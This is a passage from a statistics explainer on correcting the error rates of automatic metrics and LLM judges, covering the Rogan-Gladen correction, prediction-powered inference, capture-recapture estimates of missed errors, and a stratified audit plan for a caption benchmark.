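The same rule can give an upper limit for the share of errors a metric catches. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's AI agent for ordering food and drinks. An automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 defects. Since the check caught none of the 23, its true catch rate for such defects is probably no higher than 3/23, or 13%.

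### Correcting for known error rates

A metric's sensitivity is the share of wrong sentences that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct sentences that it passes. If t is the true share of wrong sentences, the flagged share p is:

p = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

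true rate = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With p at 12%, sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 95%, this is 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. About 933 of the 10,000 sentences are wrong, and the metric missed 187 of them.

The estimate depends on which errors the evaluator used to measure sensitivity. Suppose the 80% comes from a test in which every planted error was on the metric's list. The metric cannot detect an unlisted error, such as an invented hat, so it flags sentences with only unlisted errors 5% of the time, the same rate as for correct sentences. The table shows how the estimate changes when some of the wrong sentences contain only unlisted errors.

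| Wrong sentences with a listed error | Sensitivity to all errors | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 9.3% |
| 75% | 61% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 43% | 18.7% |
| 25% | 24% | 37.3% |

The flagged share is 12% in every row. Using a sensitivity measured on listed errors therefore gives the rate of listed errors, even if the evaluator reports it as the rate of all errors.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language models that grade answers, together with a confidence interval. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

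√[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − t)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here N is the number of sentences that the metric scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong sentences that people labeled to measure its error rates. With 100 of each, the estimate in the example is 9.3% plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because most sentences are correct and a small error in the false alarm rate applies to all of them. Labeling 160 correct sentences and 40 wrong ones instead reduces the margin to 4.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

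### When the correction fails

Small errors in specificity can ruin the estimate. If the true specificity in the example is 90% instead of 95%, the corrected rate falls from 9.3% to 2.9%. At 88% it is zero, and below that it is negative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Its specificity was 96.8%, so the researchers had to set the corrected rate to zero whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar.

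The problem is worst when errors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 sentences are wrong and specificity is 99%, the metric raises about 100 false alarms. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studied police crash reports that mention harm to pregnant women or fetuses, which are about as rare. It applied the correction only to reports that an earlier step had selected, most of which were real cases. This makes the calculation stable, but it can't recover cases that the earlier step missed.

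If a metric flags nothing, p is zero, and the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. This happened with the ordering agent, whose automatic check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A language model also graded the conversations, but its scores had no effect on the check. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts. Its rubric had no category for these problems, and it put 113 of the notes under "brand voice". Reading a grading model's comments as well as its scores is an easy way to find such errors.

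Error rates measured on one model's output may not apply to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares how well two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Subject | Judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
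| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The correction divides by this number, so a low value magnifies every other mistake. In biology, using the same error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before comparing corrected scores.

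Even when its assumptions hold, the correction may not be worth the effort. In the running example, if people check 200 random sentences and ignore the metric, the margin is 4.0 points, slightly better than the 4.4 from the correction with 200 labels. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone did better than the correction for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. By their formula, if a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, its accuracy must be at least 85% for the correction to beat human labels alone, and higher if most answers are right. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

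### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same human labels. It starts with the metric's score on a large set and adds the average difference between people and the metric on a small random sample:

estimate = flagged share of the unchecked sentences + (share people call wrong − share the metric flags, both in the checked sample)

Suppose people check 500 of the 10,000 sentences and find 9.4% wrong, while the metric flags 12.4% of those 500 and 12.0% of the other 9,500. We can then estimate the error rate without measuring the metric's sensitivity or specificity, as 12.0% + (9.4% − 12.4%) = 9.0%.

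A refined version, PPI++, gives the metric less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = share people call wrong + λ × (flagged share of the unchecked sentences − flagged share of the checked ones)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the metric, and setting it to 1 gives the same result as before. The best value here is about 0.6, which gives 9.4% + 0.6 × (12.0% − 12.4%), or about 9.2%. Adding the metric reduces the margin from 2.5 points with human labels alone to 1.9 points.

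The saving depends on how closely the metric's verdicts follow people's. When machine labels are plentiful, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule:

share of human labels saved ≈ (correlation between metric and people)²

The correlation in the example is 0.67, so the metric reduces the number of labels needed by about 45%. If half of the wrong sentences contain only unlisted errors, the correlation drops to 0.45 and the reduction to 20%. But the estimate stays unbiased, because the people checking the sample look for both listed and unlisted errors. The sensitivity correction would have given half the true rate under the same conditions.

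Researchers have tested the method on existing human-labeled datasets by hiding most of the labels and trying to recover the result. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of image classifiers on ImageNet and the relative strength of 20 chatbots. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) estimated how often AI assistants behaved unsafely in 568 conversations.

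| Task | Source of machine labels | What 100 human labels were worth | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | the classifier's own confidence | about 150 | 33% |
| Chatbot strength | GPT-4o-mini | 120 to 125 | 17% to 20% |
| Unsafe behavior | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 143 to 157 | 30% to 36% |

In the last test, Claude called about 65.5% of the conversations unsafe, while the experts called 52.5% unsafe. The combined estimate corrected this bias with 100 expert labels. Machine labels alone can't remove such a bias, however many there are. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared translation systems and found that nominal 95% intervals from a language-model metric alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels raised that rate to nearly 95%.

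*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. Those from the sensitivity correction were 76 to 96 points wide, so they give almost no information about which model people prefer.

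Prediction-powered inference gives a biased result if the checked sentences aren't representative, for example because the evaluator picked difficult images for the audit or reused labels from an older model's captions. Lee and colleagues note that the sensitivity correction still works if the checked set contains more errors than the full set, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that PPI++ could do worse than human labels alone when labels were scarce. Merad and colleagues advise having at least 50 labels in each group of items analyzed separately, or using a method designed for smaller samples.

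### Errors that nobody found

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If people overlook an error, it is missing from the estimate too. Two people who check the same text independently can give an idea of how many errors remain:

estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

Suppose the first checker finds 40 errors, the second finds 50, and 25 of these are the same. The second checker found 25 of the first one's 40 errors, or 62.5%. If the second checker also found 62.5% of all errors, the total is 50 ÷ 0.625, or 80. Together they found 40 + 50 − 25 = 65, so both missed about 15. The 95% range for the estimated total of 80, allowing for chance alone, is roughly 67 to 92.

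The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that finding one doesn't depend on whether the other checker found it. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a set of captions contains 100 easy errors, of which each checker finds 90%, and 100 hard ones, of which each finds 20%. Each checker finds 110 errors, and about 85 of them are the same. The formula estimates a total of 142, which would mean that the two checkers together missed 7 errors, but they actually missed 65.

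Errors that neither checker could notice, such as an error in a detail too small to see, don't affect the formula, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. But it can be too high if the checkers divide the work, for example if one concentrates on colors and the other on objects, or if they count correct text as wrong. Someone should confirm the marked errors before doing the calculation.

When two annotators checked 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives a total of about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 they found together. They may have found nearly everything, or both may have found mainly the obvious defects.

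In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a person found four errors in how research papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these and three others. The formula estimates a total of 4 × 4 ÷ 1 = 16 errors, but the estimate would be 8 if they had found two errors in common instead of one. With so little overlap, we can safely conclude only that neither list was complete.

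### An audit plan for a caption benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 500 images and a model's descriptions average 20 sentences each, for a total of 10,000 sentences. An evaluator can sort the sentences into three groups, or strata, according to what the metric did with them, and draw a random sample from each. The results below are invented.

| Group | Sentences | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated errors |
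|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 100 | 62 | 744 |
| Listed object, not flagged | 5,800 | 300 | 18 | 348 |
| No listed object | 3,000 | 200 | 16 | 240 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 96 | 1,332 |

The estimated number of errors in each group is the share of its sampled sentences found wrong, multiplied by the size of the group. The estimated total error rate is 13.3%, with a margin of 2.2 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 890 sentences to be this precise. Dividing the 96 sentences found wrong by the 600 sampled would give 16%, which is too high because flagged sentences make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

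The metric's 12% is close to the true error rate here only because its 456 false alarms nearly offset the 588 errors it missed, which were 44% of all errors. A model with a different writing style could have the same flagged share but a very different error rate.

The checkers should see the image and the full caption but not the metric's verdict, and mark every error in the chosen sentence, whether or not it is on the list. A second person should independently check 200 of the 600 sentences. To learn which kinds of error the checkers overlook, the evaluator should also plant about 20 known errors, including unlisted objects, colors and relations, and leave them out of the results. At one minute per sentence and the $22 an hour that Ananthram and colleagues paid their annotators, the 800 checks would cost about $300.

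Sentences sampled from across all 500 captions are nearly independent. Checking every sentence in 30 captions would be quicker, but those 600 sentences would give a less precise estimate if errors cluster in certain captions. Neither method measures what the captions leave out, so people also need to list the main contents of perhaps 50 random images and compare the lists with the captions.

The evaluator can then publish these figures beside the headline score:

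| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw score and label list | 12.0% of sentences flagged, 80 objects |
| Audited error rate | 13.3% (95% interval 11.1% to 15.6%) |
| False alarms | 38 of 100 flagged sentences |
| Missed errors | about 588 (95% interval 400 to 780) |
| Types of missed error in the sample | 12 unlisted objects, 13 attributes, 5 relations, 4 other |
| Second check | 30 and 28 errors found, 24 shared, estimated total 35 |
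| Coverage | 71% of the main contents of 50 images |

An evaluator comparing two models should audit both on the same images. In Gao and colleagues' translation data, using different inputs for each system increased the variance of prediction-powered comparisons by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. If each model's error rate has a margin of 2.2 points and the two audits are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about 3.2 points, so an audit of this size can't confirm a one-point improvement. Halving the margin would take four times as many sentences.
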